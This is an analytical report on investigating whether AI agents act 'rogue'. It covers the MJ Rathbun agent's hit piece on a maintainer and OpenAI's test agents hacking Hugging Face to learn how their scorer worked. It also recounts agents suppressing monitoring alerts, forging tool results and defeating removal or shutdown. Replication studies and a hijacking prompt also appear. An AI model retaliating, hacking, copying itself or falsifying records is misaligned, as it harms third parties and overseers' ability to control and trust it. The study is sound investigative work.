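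Silence is stronger evidence that an agent has no owner when the enquiry threatens a consequence that an owner would want to avoid. Suppose that 40% of living owners ignore a polite enquiry, and that nobody ever answers for an agent without an owner. Silence is then 2.5 times as likely if there is no owner as it is if there is a living one. If the host threatens to suspend the server and only 5% of living owners ignore that, the ratio rises to 20.

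Even that may not be enough. If one in a hundred of the customers who receive such a notice has died or disappeared, a ratio of 20 raises the probability that a silent customer is one of them to only about 17%. The other silent customers are alive but missed the notice or are hiding. A second e-mail to the same address adds little evidence, because whatever prevented a reply to the first will probably prevent a reply to the second.

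The next step is legal process, such as a subpoena to the host or the bank for the owner's telephone number and home address. The investigator can then try to reach the owner without going through the agent's mailbox. Talking to someone at the owner's home, or finding a death certificate, can settle questions that remain open after a month of e-mail.

A successful notice also establishes a date by which the owner knew about the problem. If the owner acknowledges the complaint on Monday and the agent is still doing the same thing on Thursday, the owner can no longer say they didn't know about it.

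### The agent called MJ Rathbun

In February 2026, an agent with an unknown owner, calling itself MJ Rathbun, published a blog post accusing Scott Shambaugh of prejudice. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. He had closed a request from a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun that proposed a small performance improvement, and the account replied with a link to the post. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a note named after Shambaugh's own account of the incident, pointed out that the code was clearly AI-generated. The GitHub profile also had a row of crustacean emoji of the kind popular with users of OpenClaw, the agent program behind much of Moltbook. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI harm, dates the attack to 11 February and lists the agent's deployer as unknown.

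Outsiders could learn a good deal about the agent from GitHub's public activity records. Shambaugh's follow-up to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes activity at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The hit piece appeared eight hours in. Shambaugh took this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time, but the timing doesn't show whether somebody had told it to retaliate.

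Neither the records nor the agent's own comments identified the owner. In one comment, the agent wrote that its operator had told it not to waste effort arguing with maintainers, but it gave its own account name as the operator. Shambaugh asked everyone who ran an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs, and at first nobody claimed it.

To test any claim of ownership, Shambaugh asked anyone who came forward to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. They could stay anonymous. This test would rule out a prankster with no access to the accounts, but not the agent itself, which could post a key the same way it could post a blog entry, or someone who had stolen the password.

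The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reprints the post in which Shambaugh quotes and analyses the operator's statement. The operator said they had set the agent up as a "social experiment" to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and had given it very little guidance. A typical message was "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. They said that when the agent reported the bad reaction, they told it only to act more professionally.

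So the agent had looked abandoned for most of a week, while by the operator's own account someone was receiving its reports and replying. Shambaugh notes that the attack stayed online even after the agent apologised for it, which had seemed to confirm that there was no operator. The operator may not have bothered to take it down.

Outsiders could check only part of the statement:

- **Control of the agent.** The statement appeared on the agent's blog, so its author had access to that account. It contained spelling mistakes and curly apostrophes, whereas the agent's posts used straight ones, which suggests that a person wrote it in a word processor.
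- **The standing instructions.** The operator published SOUL.md, the file that sets out the agent's personality. The agent published nearly the same text, without the last few lines. This is weaker support than it looks, because the operator could post to the agent's blog and could have supplied both versions.
- **The timing of the reprimand.** The agent had already written that its operator corrected it only after the attack. That comment predates the operator's statement, which makes it somewhat more useful. But it quotes instructions to work things out with maintainers and save effort, while the operator says that "you should act more professional" was the whole message. The agent may have been paraphrasing, or one of the accounts is incomplete.
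- **The absence of an order to attack.** Nobody outside could check this. It would take the agent's full transcript, and the public had only its activity on GitHub.

The model providers might have held parts of the transcript, but the operator said they had switched between several providers, so that no single company had a full record. Shambaugh wanted to see the history of the SOUL.md file. Then, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026), the operator deleted the agent's virtual machine and its rented server, so any records kept only there are gone.

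The history of SOUL.md mattered because the agent could edit its own instructions and the finished file doesn't record who wrote each line. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down" when it was right. Some lines have a human's spelling mistakes, while others look machine-written, and the operator said they didn't know when "Don't stand down" had got in. If the operator wrote that line, a combative reply was a predictable result of their instructions, but if the agent added it, the agent was following an order that no person had given.

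Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the attack without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that no agent was involved and a person wrote it or prompted a chatbot by hand. He was careful, but he was also the target. His estimates seem reasonable, though the 20% may be a little low because the only witness was anonymous and had an obvious reason to deny that the attack was ordered or approved.

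### Records that bear on intention

The records that Shambaugh lacked are the ones any investigator would need to find out what an owner authorised.

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open | Who else may have a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The task and any limits the owner wrote down | Whether the agent rewrote them later | The model provider, if it keeps transcripts |
| Permissions | What the agent was able to reach | Whether the owner wanted it to use that access | The host, or the service that gave the access |
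| Spending limits | Roughly how much activity the owner expected | What the owner wanted the money spent on | The host, model provider or bank |
| Messages and approvals during the run | Whether a person agreed to a particular step | Whether that person read what they approved | The model provider, for some of them |
| Earlier warnings | When the owner could have learned of similar conduct | Whether anyone understood them | Whoever sent the warning |

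The owner normally holds all five.

Permissions are easy to misread. The price-watching agent can use a bank card, so it can technically buy almost anything. If it bought a stolen phone, its access to the card would show that the owner had trusted it with money, but not that she wanted the phone. A $50 limit on each purchase would be better evidence of her wishes, because she would have had to choose it.

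Written instructions can also answer only part of the question. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, pointed out that in the July attack OpenAI had authorised the hacking but not the target. OpenAI calls the actions "unintended" in its technical report. The isolated test environment is decent evidence for that, since a company that wanted its agents on the internet would have had little reason to build one.

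Sometimes an agent's instructions are the only thing restraining it. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, mentions testimony to Congress that many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on prompts to restrain those models. If a company wrote down what an agent must not do only in a prompt, an investigator who can't get the prompt can't know the limit existed.

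An owner may never have formed a clear intention about what the agent should do. Bollinger and colleagues found that as agents prove useful, people review their work less critically, lose track of what they have done and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up. After six months of clicking "approve", a manager may not know whether they authorised a particular step, even though the log would record their approval.

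The owner's records may also have gaps that the agent created. OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A log without warnings is therefore weaker evidence if the agent could have reached the system that writes it.

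### Why owners misreport what they meant

An owner who says "it went rogue" shifts the blame from a person to a program. This helps a criminal who sent an agent to break into a company, or a company that was careless. The operator of MJ Rathbun might also have wanted attention, since an agent that attacks someone unprompted attracts far more of it than a person who used a chatbot to write an insult.

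Other owners have a reason to claim they intended conduct they never planned. Suppose a host notices that an agent has tripled its activity overnight and asks the customer whether this was deliberate. If the customer admits to not knowing, the host may suspend the account. Saying yes keeps the agent running, so an owner who earns money from it may say yes before looking into what happened.

A host can make both kinds of false answer harder to give by asking an open question, such as what the agent was doing on Tuesday night and why, and by leaving some details out of the notice. An owner who planned the activity should be able to supply at least a few of those details, while one who is covering for the agent will mostly repeat what the host has already said. These steps would not expose an agent answering in the owner's name, because the agent may know the details better than the owner does.

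Records from before the incident are better evidence than explanations given afterwards. A dated instruction not to contact outside servers is good evidence that the owner did not want the agent to do so, if someone other than the owner can confirm the date. Admissions that hurt the owner also deserve more weight than denials. OpenAI's concession that earlier signals could have prompted a faster response is easier to believe than its statement that the attack was unintended, although both are probably true.

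### California's suit against OpenAI

Governments can demand records that other investigators can only request. A letter of 4 August from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) put OpenAI on formal notice over the July attack. Park reports that Iowa and a coalition of other states told the company to preserve its evidence. Alabama issued a subpoena later that month, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). California served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

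A subpoena does not guarantee a full answer. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI responded to the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told Boone that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and was sharing information with the Attorney General's office. He also said the suit singled OpenAI out over a problem that every major AI company has identified.

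Yet the state did learn something that outsiders could not have found out, even by watching OpenAI's network traffic. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, and the opening pages of the complaint don't define losing control.

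The lawsuit gives California stronger tools. In an American civil case, each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can order a company to hand over what it has withheld and penalise it if it refuses. OpenAI can still object that a request is too broad or that a document is legally privileged. The case was less than three weeks old in early December, so it is too soon to know what records it will produce. Getting this far also took four months, even though OpenAI had publicly said the agents were its own. An anonymous owner who deletes a server within days would be much harder to pursue.

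The complaint calls the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It does not accuse OpenAI of wanting the attack, which would be harder to prove. To show that the attack was foreseeable, the state can point to dated events, such as the alerts of 27 June and 5 July and OpenAI's decision to resume testing on 7 July.

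Asking what was foreseeable could be useful in smaller cases too. Nobody can now establish whether MJ Rathbun's operator wanted a maintainer attacked. It is much easier to judge whether the operator should have expected trouble from an agent that had its own blog, had instructions not to back down, and published posts that nobody read beforehand.

An attack that OpenAI could have foreseen could still be the work of rogue agents. The complaint implies otherwise when it dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. California could win without showing what OpenAI authorised its agents to do, but an investigator whose criterion for "rogue" depends on authorisation would still need the instructions and the approvals.

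## Checking whether the agent copies itself or resists removal

An investigator who can't get the owner's instructions can still watch whether the agent copies itself or resists removal. Both are things the agent does, so they look much easier to check than what somebody authorised. For example, the host can suspend the agent and see whether it comes back.

### What a host sees when it suspends an agent

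Suppose the host stops the price-watching agent's server at 10:00. Processor load and traffic drop to zero. At 10:04 a new server starts under the same account and begins contacting the same shops. The host could easily conclude that the agent has defended itself.

But an agent can't do anything once its software has stopped. Whatever started the new server was either running somewhere else at 10:04 or had been set up in advance. It could have been another copy of the agent, but there are several duller possibilities:

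- **Automatic restart.** Cloud customers can often set a minimum number of running servers. When one stops, the cloud company's own software starts a replacement.
- **A backup server.** Some businesses keep a spare, sometimes at another company, that takes over when the main server stops answering.
- **A scheduled job.** A timer starts the program at set times, whether or not anyone has stopped it. The security company Akamai describes cryptocurrency-mining malware with a job that checks every 15 minutes whether the malware is running and relaunches it if it isn't. No AI takes part in that decision.
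- **The owner.** She may notice that the purchases have stopped, assume that something broke and start the agent again.
- **A forgotten copy.** *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that copies an organisation believes it has shut down can keep running with nobody overseeing them. The suspension may only have made somebody notice one.

The host can also make the opposite mistake and think the agent has gone when it has moved to a backup server at another company. The host sees no further activity, but the shops keep receiving orders from a new address.

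### Separating a restart from resistance

The host should start with the account that created the new server. Cloud companies generally log each request to start a machine, along with the account, key and address it came from. If the cloud's restart service made the request, the log will normally show that. If the request came from a login with a password and a code sent to the owner's phone, the owner probably made it. A request made with the agent's own key points to the agent or a copy of it, unless the owner also uses that key. The most suspicious case is a new server under an unrelated customer's account. The host can ask that customer whether they know anything about it.

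The restart rule's date also matters. A rule set up in March explains a return in July without any reaction to the suspension. However, the host should compare the rule's date with its first warning rather than with the suspension, because the price-watching agent reads its owner's mailbox. If the host emailed a notice on 1 July and suspended the server on 15 July, the agent had two weeks to prepare. A rule created on 2 July would be suspicious, although the owner might have created it to keep her business running. The agent may also have added an old rule as routine maintenance if it manages its own server.

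The host can then remove the rule, stop the server again and see whether the response changes. A timer repeats the same action each time, and fails in the same way if that action is blocked. If the next attempt uses a different key or account, the agent or the owner is probably choosing a new approach. The speed of the response helps to tell them apart, as it did with the decoy servers that required visitors to adapt to an error. A new approach within seconds at three in the morning is unlikely to be the owner's, unless she wrote a fallback plan in advance.

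Removing any restart rule before suspending the agent makes the experiment much more informative. Suppose 90% of agents that resist removal come back after a suspension, and 30% of ordinary servers also come back, because of restart rules or their owners. A resisting agent is then three times as likely to come back as an ordinary server. If removing the rules cuts the figure for ordinary servers to 3%, and resisting agents come back as often as before, a resisting agent is 30 times as likely to come back.

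| Question | What the host can establish alone | What it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Which account started the new copy? | The account, key and address, if the copy is on its own platform | Who was using the key |
| Did the restart rule exist before the first warning? | The date of any rule in its own control panel | The date of a rule kept at another company, or who wanted the rule |
| Did the response change with the obstacle? | Each attempt on its own platform | Attempts elsewhere, or whether the owner was behind them |

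A rule stored inside the rented machine falls in between, because the host would have to examine a copy of the disk to find it.

Repeated suspensions let the agent run again between them. That is tolerable if the agent is reselling headphones. If it is breaking into other people's computers, the host should skip the repeated suspensions, copy the machine's contents and then suspend the whole account at once.

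Even a clear finding that an agent resists removal doesn't show why it resists. The owner may have told it to keep the business online whatever happened, in which case it would be resisting the host on her orders.

### Copies of the software and copies of the model

Checking whether an agent has copied itself takes more than looking for a new server, because the agent can copy its harness, its model or both, and the two leave very different evidence.

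The price-watching agent's harness, with its instructions and passwords, is small enough to copy in seconds and can run on a cheap server. Copying it would not cause a large transfer or heavy computing use, because the model runs on the provider's servers. The host would see the new machine only if it was on the host's own platform. The model provider might have a better chance of detecting the copy, since it and the original would send requests under the same account, perhaps from two addresses. But an owner who had rented a second server would produce the same pattern.

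Copying the model is much easier to notice. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had agents copy an open-weight model with about 119 gigabytes of files. Sending that much over a one-gigabit connection takes about 16 minutes. The compressed files of Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 1.5 terabytes, would take more than three hours. The new copy then needs powerful GPUs, which are heavily used whenever the agent is reasoning. An agent built on a commercial model normally can't copy the model, because the files stay with the company that runs it.

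Researchers have used "self-replication" both for copying that includes the model's files and for copying that does not. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) points out that METR's original 2023 framework did not require an agent to obtain the model's files. The agents in the 2025 study copied the full model, so their copies could keep working without an outside connection. Anyone who reports that an agent has copied itself should therefore say what it copied.

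A host can miss a copied model if it looks only for a large transfer between two suspect machines. In some of the runs by Air and colleagues, the agent downloaded the model from Hugging Face, where it is publicly available, instead of sending it from the first machine. False alarms are probably more common than missed copies. AI companies routinely move large models and start GPU servers, so this activity means little on their accounts, but it would be a good reason to call a small retailer that has never rented a GPU.

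### How well agents can copy themselves

An investigator who finds an agent's software on a second machine now has much less reason to assume that a person put it there, though that was a reasonable assumption until recently.

AISI's RepliBench, published in 2025, tested skills an agent needs to copy itself, including obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's files, installing them on new machines and keeping access. It never required a model to do everything in one run, so a high score did not show that the model could copy itself from start to finish. Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% in 15 of 20 groups of tasks when it had ten tries at each task. They also cite AISI's finding that measured ability at self-replication rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

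*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that put the steps together in a computer worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine. Older worms carried a fixed set of attacks, but this one used an open-weight model to work out an attack for each machine it encountered. The researchers, most of them at the University of Toronto, ran it 15 times in a sealed test network of 33 virtual machines, leaving it alone for seven days each time. On average the worm copied itself to 20.4 machines, or 62% of the network. In some runs it reached a seventh generation, meaning copies seven steps from the original.

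Those runs tested whether the worm could copy its software, but not whether it could copy its model. To save hardware, all the copies used a shared pool of GPUs for their reasoning. In a separate test with GPUs attached to the target machines, the worm installed both the model and its own software in 69% of 32 attempts.

The test network was an easy target because every machine had at least one planted weakness and none ran antivirus or other active defences. The researchers also left out features that would make the worm hard to detect or remove. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that such a worm still needs vulnerable machines within reach, working passwords or exploits, and computing power for planning. Defenders can stop it from spreading by removing any one of these.

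The worm could rewrite its own software and sometimes did so after a failed attempt, so Guan and colleagues counted a copy only when the worm's logs agreed with a direct inspection of the machine. An incident responder who recovers an agent's own list of its copies should check it against the machines in the same way.

Surviving copies can also break into a cleaned machine again. The worm attacks any vulnerable machine that doesn't already have a copy, including brand-new ones, so reinfection alone doesn't show that the worm is resisting removal. To find out whether removal made any difference, the machine's host would have to compare how quickly the worm infected cleaned machines and new ones.

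Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade tested agents on a shorter task. Each agent had to break into one server with a planted weakness and install a working copy of a model there. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model that runs on a single GPU, copied itself in 16 of the 48 runs in which it didn't refuse the task. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 such runs, though it copied a Qwen model's files because it had no access to its own. Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier, succeeded in only 2 of 36. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so agents can probably do more now than these results show.

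In a further test, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B with a single prompt on a rented machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers had prepared all the machines and told the agents where to find their targets. They think finding suitable GPU servers to break into would probably be the main obstacle on the real internet.

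In all the 2026 experiments, people had told the agents to spread, so the results show that agents can spread but not whether they would do so unprompted. According to Air and colleagues, AISI saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own evaluations. They also cite *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), in which more than half of the tested models tried to replicate under operational pressure when they had access to a cluster of machines. Human administrators also make copies under such pressure, so a host that saw copies appear under a customer's account would have no reason to think anything was wrong.

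### The cryptomining agent of October 2026

In October 2026 the press reported on an agent that seemed to spread by itself and come back after removal. Fadilpašić (2026) called the agent rogue in the headline, *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, but the rest of the reporting suggests that it had human operators.

The security company Symantec had set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI model on the open internet. According to *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026), the decoy captured the agent's full instructions that summer. Any model that received these instructions was supposed to find vulnerable machines, steal passwords and databases, install cryptocurrency miners and reinfect compromised machines. It could take up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval.

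Markovic (2026) explains in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* that the operators sent the decoy their whole working prompt because they expected a real model to carry it out. The prompt told the model to be devoted to its operator. It also told the model to keep going without permission, an instruction the operators called "Skynet" mode. Poireault quotes Symantec's description that "an operator can hand the model a goal and let it work".

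This is good evidence that somebody directed the agent when setting it up, but much weaker evidence that anybody was supervising it by the summer. A program may well have sent the prompt automatically, in which case the decoy would have received the same text even if the operators had stopped supervising the agent. Neither article identifies the operators.

Nobody at Symantec saw the agent spread, either. The decoy recorded the instructions but did not carry them out. A day later it received a request from another address to decode a script that installs mining software, and it did not run that script. So the evidence shows what the operators designed the agent to do, but not how often it succeeded. The decoy received more than 127,000 requests in total, but that number doesn't measure the agent's success because it includes all kinds of scanning and attempts to use stolen keys.

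An agent can also "recruit" another model without copying itself, by using an exposed model to do its reasoning while its own software attacks other machines. The exposed model's owner would see many strange requests and a higher computing bill, but might find no copy of the agent on the server.

If a victim removed the miner and the agent put it back, the agent would be resisting removal, but it would also be following its instructions. It could count as rogue based on its behavior, but not if "rogue" means that nobody directs it. An investigator who had the victim's logs but not the prompt might be unable to tell that the agent had been given instructions.

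### METR's two assessments of shutdown

Whether anyone can stop an agent that copies itself depends on where the copies are. METR has published two assessments that seem to conflict. In its 2024 work on what it called rogue replication, it judged that shutting down agents spread across hidden clusters of computers would be impractical. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its May 2026 findings that agents inside the four AI companies it studied could not hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation by the company, or keep one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

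The two assessments are compatible because they concern different situations. In 2024 METR considered agents already established on machines that the authorities had not located. In 2026 it asked whether existing agents could get away with something similar on their own developer's machines. An agent could be too clumsy to reach a hidden cluster even if it would be very hard to stop once there.

How hard it is to shut down an AI system depends heavily on where it is running. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutdown as relatively straightforward when the system is confined to data centres, and much harder when it has spread to devices such as personal computers. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites a RAND report on what governments might try in the worst case, including disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the global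 internet.

A company investigating its own agents also has far better evidence than an outsider. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) explains that a rogue agent would have to keep its transcripts, command histories, cloud records and credentials consistent with one another, and that a single inconsistency could expose it. METR found that agents made obvious mistakes when they tried to deceive the people and systems watching them. Outside the company, those records belong to several organisations, so an agent can contradict itself without anyone being able to notice.

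METR's reassurance also depends on somebody actually investigating. Nobody at OpenAI was doing so while its agents were attacking Hugging Face in July.

The finding is also getting old. It covers agents "as of February and March 2026", according to METR's full wording, which Vermes quotes in *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*. In May, METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the coming months, and about half a year has passed since.

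## Inferring what the agent is trying to do

An agent that returns after a suspension may be trying to stay running, or it may only be trying to finish a job that it can't do while switched off. The difference matters for definitions that call an agent rogue when it pursues a goal its owner never intended. To apply them, an investigator has to know both the agent's goal and the owner's intentions, and nobody can observe a goal directly. If the price-watching agent fills a warehouse with headphones that nobody wants, its orders look the same whether it is trying to make money and misjudging the market or trying to buy as many headphones as it can.

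### Why any behaviour fits many goals

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that more observation doesn't necessarily solve this problem. The paper is about machines that learn what people want by watching them, but the core of the argument applies to any agent whose competence is unknown.

Armstrong and Mindermann divide the explanation of behaviour into two parts. A reward function, R, describes the agent's goal by scoring every possible action in every situation. A planner, p, turns the goal into behaviour, and includes all of the agent's skill and mistakes. Together, R and p produce a policy, π, which specifies what the agent does in each situation. A goal and a planner fit the behaviour if p(R) = π. To make the observer's job as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already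 knows the whole policy.

Even then, every goal is consistent with π, because for any goal there is a planner that ignores it and produces π. The obvious objection is that such a planner is absurd and we should choose the simplest explanation instead.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a goal and a planner. By this measure, some absurd explanations are among the simplest, such as that the agent has no goal, only fixed habits, or that at every moment it wants exactly the action it takes. Either can be written as the agent's policy plus a few lines of code. No explanation that fits can be much shorter than the policy, because the policy can be derived from it. A sensible explanation is probably longer, since it has to describe the agent's particular biases, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this without proving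 it. They also have to assume a reasonable programming language, because one could be designed to make the true explanation the shortest.

Choosing the simplest explanation also doesn't distinguish a goal from its opposite. Suppose a chess player loses every game. The player may want to win and be very bad at it, or want to lose and be very good at it. Mathematically, the second explanation is the first with a minus sign in front of both the goal and the planner, which makes it hardly any longer. The two signs cancel, so both explanations predict the same move in every position, and watching more games wouldn't help.

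At a chess club, anyone would assume that a player wants to win, because most people who sit down to play do. Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for beliefs like this about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. These assumptions can't come from observation alone.

With such an assumption, changing the situation can help us infer the agent's goal. For example, we could give the player more time for each move. If extra thought makes people better at getting what they want, a player who wants to win should start losing less often, while one who wants to lose should lose faster. Armstrong and Mindermann cite earlier work showing that enough varied situations can reveal the goal of an agent that always acts optimally. If nobody knows how rational the agent is, varying the situations may not help.

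### Predicting an agent without settling its goal

An investigator may only need a description that predicts what the agent will do next, rather than its true goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this approach the intentional stance. We treat a system as if it had beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do whatever makes sense given them. One of his examples was a chess computer, whose moves are far easier to predict by assuming that it wants to win than by studying its circuits. On this view, we can reasonably say that an agent "wants" something as long as predictions based on that assumption keep coming true.

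Predicting what an agent will do is enough for many practical decisions. A host that needs to know which machine an intruder will attack next doesn't have to choose between explanations that predict the same machine. But prediction may not settle whether the agent is rogue. If an agent told to win chess games loses them all, it may be incompetent or it may be losing on purpose. Only the incompetent agent is still pursuing its owner's goal, even if both would make identical moves.

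Real observers also see only a few days of an agent's behaviour, not its whole policy, and several sensible goals may fit what they see. An intruder that copies test data may want the answers, or it may want to know how the test is marked. These goals would lead to different behaviour later, since an intruder that wanted only the answers should stop once it had them. An observer who can't choose the agent's situations has to hope for one in which the likely goals lead to different actions.

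An agent's actions can sometimes help distinguish between its possible goals. At Hugging Face, the agents were interested only in the datasets connected with hacking tests, which suggested that they were not stealing for profit. But this is nearly useless for deciding whether they wanted the answers or the marking scheme, because either goal would lead them to the same datasets.

Other changes in behaviour can mislead. The attack slowed on 12 July, a day before Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped running at about the same moment. They think an outside process probably shut those agents down, though they don't know which one or why. An observer who saw only the slowdown could easily have concluded that the agents had found what they came for or had given up.

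A defender can also use decoys to infer what the agent is trying to do. For example, the defender could leave three folders, labelled as customer payment details, test answers and marking software, and see which one the agent opens first. But the defender would have to let the intrusion continue while watching, and the agent might open all three folders or, if it is capable, recognise the trap.

### What Hugging Face inferred in July

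Hugging Face gave no motive in its first notice on 16 July, but it did mention "decoy activity", which implies that the intruder meant some of its actions to distract people. A failed experiment can look much the same in a log. Wijk and colleagues later found that the agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks but very rarely about hiding from people. Some of the supposed decoys may therefore have been failed attempts at something else.

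By 27 July, Hugging Face had OpenAI's help and believed that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on ExploitGym, the agent's hacking test. Its summary, which Schneier quotes, says the agent had worked out that Hugging Face might host the test's models, datasets and reference solutions. Hugging Face introduced this account with "As far as we were able to infer". OpenAI had said much the same, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, which describes the agents as breaking in to steal solutions.

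Hugging Face was right about the cheating. It was only partly right about what the agents hoped to find.

### What the transcripts added

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1.2 million entries from the agents' improvised message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so AI agents did most of the reading, searching for particular kinds of behaviour and picking out passages for the three researchers to check.

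To check whether important transcripts were missing, the researchers took 100 random messages from the board and had an AI agent trace each one to its author. The agent found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for another six. The researchers concluded that they had transcripts of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

To study motives, they looked at 100 agents that joined the attack on the morning of 11 July, in the hour when the most agents joined. An AI model labelled the reasons it found in each transcript, and one agent could have several.

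| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to break into | 25 |
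| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer is the software that marks the test. At least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of the top two reasons. The AI model also chose a main motive for each agent, which was interest in the scorer for about 60% and interest in solutions or other agents' attempts for about 30%. These percentages are rough, because Wijk and colleagues did not check the labels carefully and say the two motives were often hard to separate. For example, an agent might have wanted to read another agent's attempt to see how the scorer had treated it. Learning how the scorer worked is probably the best single description of what most of these agents wanted.

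The rules of the test explain why the scorer mattered so much. Each agent had to break into a program through one particular flaw and bring back a secret code as proof, which was impossible for an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the codes without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing the test, and they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its code the wrong way. They therefore needed to know how to get their codes past the scorer.

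The agents were wrong about the scorer. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI was not checking how the agents got their codes, so they could have submitted the calculated ones and received full marks. An outsider who knew the real marking rules, and assumed the agents knew them too, might reasonably have concluded that the agents weren't after a good mark, because they could already have had one. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the mistaken belief is part of the planner. It was visible in the agents' written reasoning, whereas Hugging Face's log could show only what they did because of it.

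The agents also differed from one another. One of the main coordinators hoped that Hugging Face's machines were running the programs the agents had to break into, which would have let the agents replace them with easier ones. It seemed to lose interest after other agents found no connection, but its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget.

Other agents gave up their own chances of passing to help the group find out what happened when the scorer ran. The group could learn this only from agents willing to risk their own tasks. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated to end its run early for such an experiment, but it agreed after others urged it to, reasoning that its own chances were already close to zero. An observer who assumed that each agent wanted only to pass its own test would have predicted this behavior poorly.

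It is less clear why the agents helped. They often wrote of helping their "peers", but an OpenAI researcher pointed out that they had been trained to work with other agents in certain cases. They may also have treated messages on the board as instructions. A trained habit, obedience and a wish to help could each have produced the same messages.

Some evidence about the agents' goals comes from things they chose not to do. One agent found a way to send e-mail and considered asking a dataset's owner for access. It asked the other agents whether they objected, and one vetoed the plan because it would mean manipulating a real person. The first agent then dropped the plan. Hugging Face could not have learned this from its own records, because no agent sent the e-mail.

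### Limits of the inquiry

OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions and a period from 26 June to 13 July. They left out whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that in late July METR had called for inquiries into what "motives" drive such incidents and how training and deployment give rise to them. The investigation at OpenAI could address only the question of motives.

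The researchers also couldn't experiment on the main model. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had since deactivated and encrypted. With access to it, the researchers could have told a new agent that nobody would check how it got its code, and seen whether it still went looking for the scorer. Without that access, they were, like an outside observer, studying a situation they had not chosen and could not change.

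Relying on AI readers caused further problems. The researchers mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the attackers. It made errors that they sometimes took a long time to notice, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless-sounding description. GPT-5.6 Sol's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The researchers did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

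At least 96 of the transcripts, more than 7%, contained false tool results. Agents had found ways to make the record show output that the listed command had not produced, and were practising for the scorer they expected to read their transcripts. Every false result the researchers found was a small, obvious test, and they found no agent that had rewritten earlier entries. But skilful forgeries would be harder to find, so these cases can't show how many of those there were.

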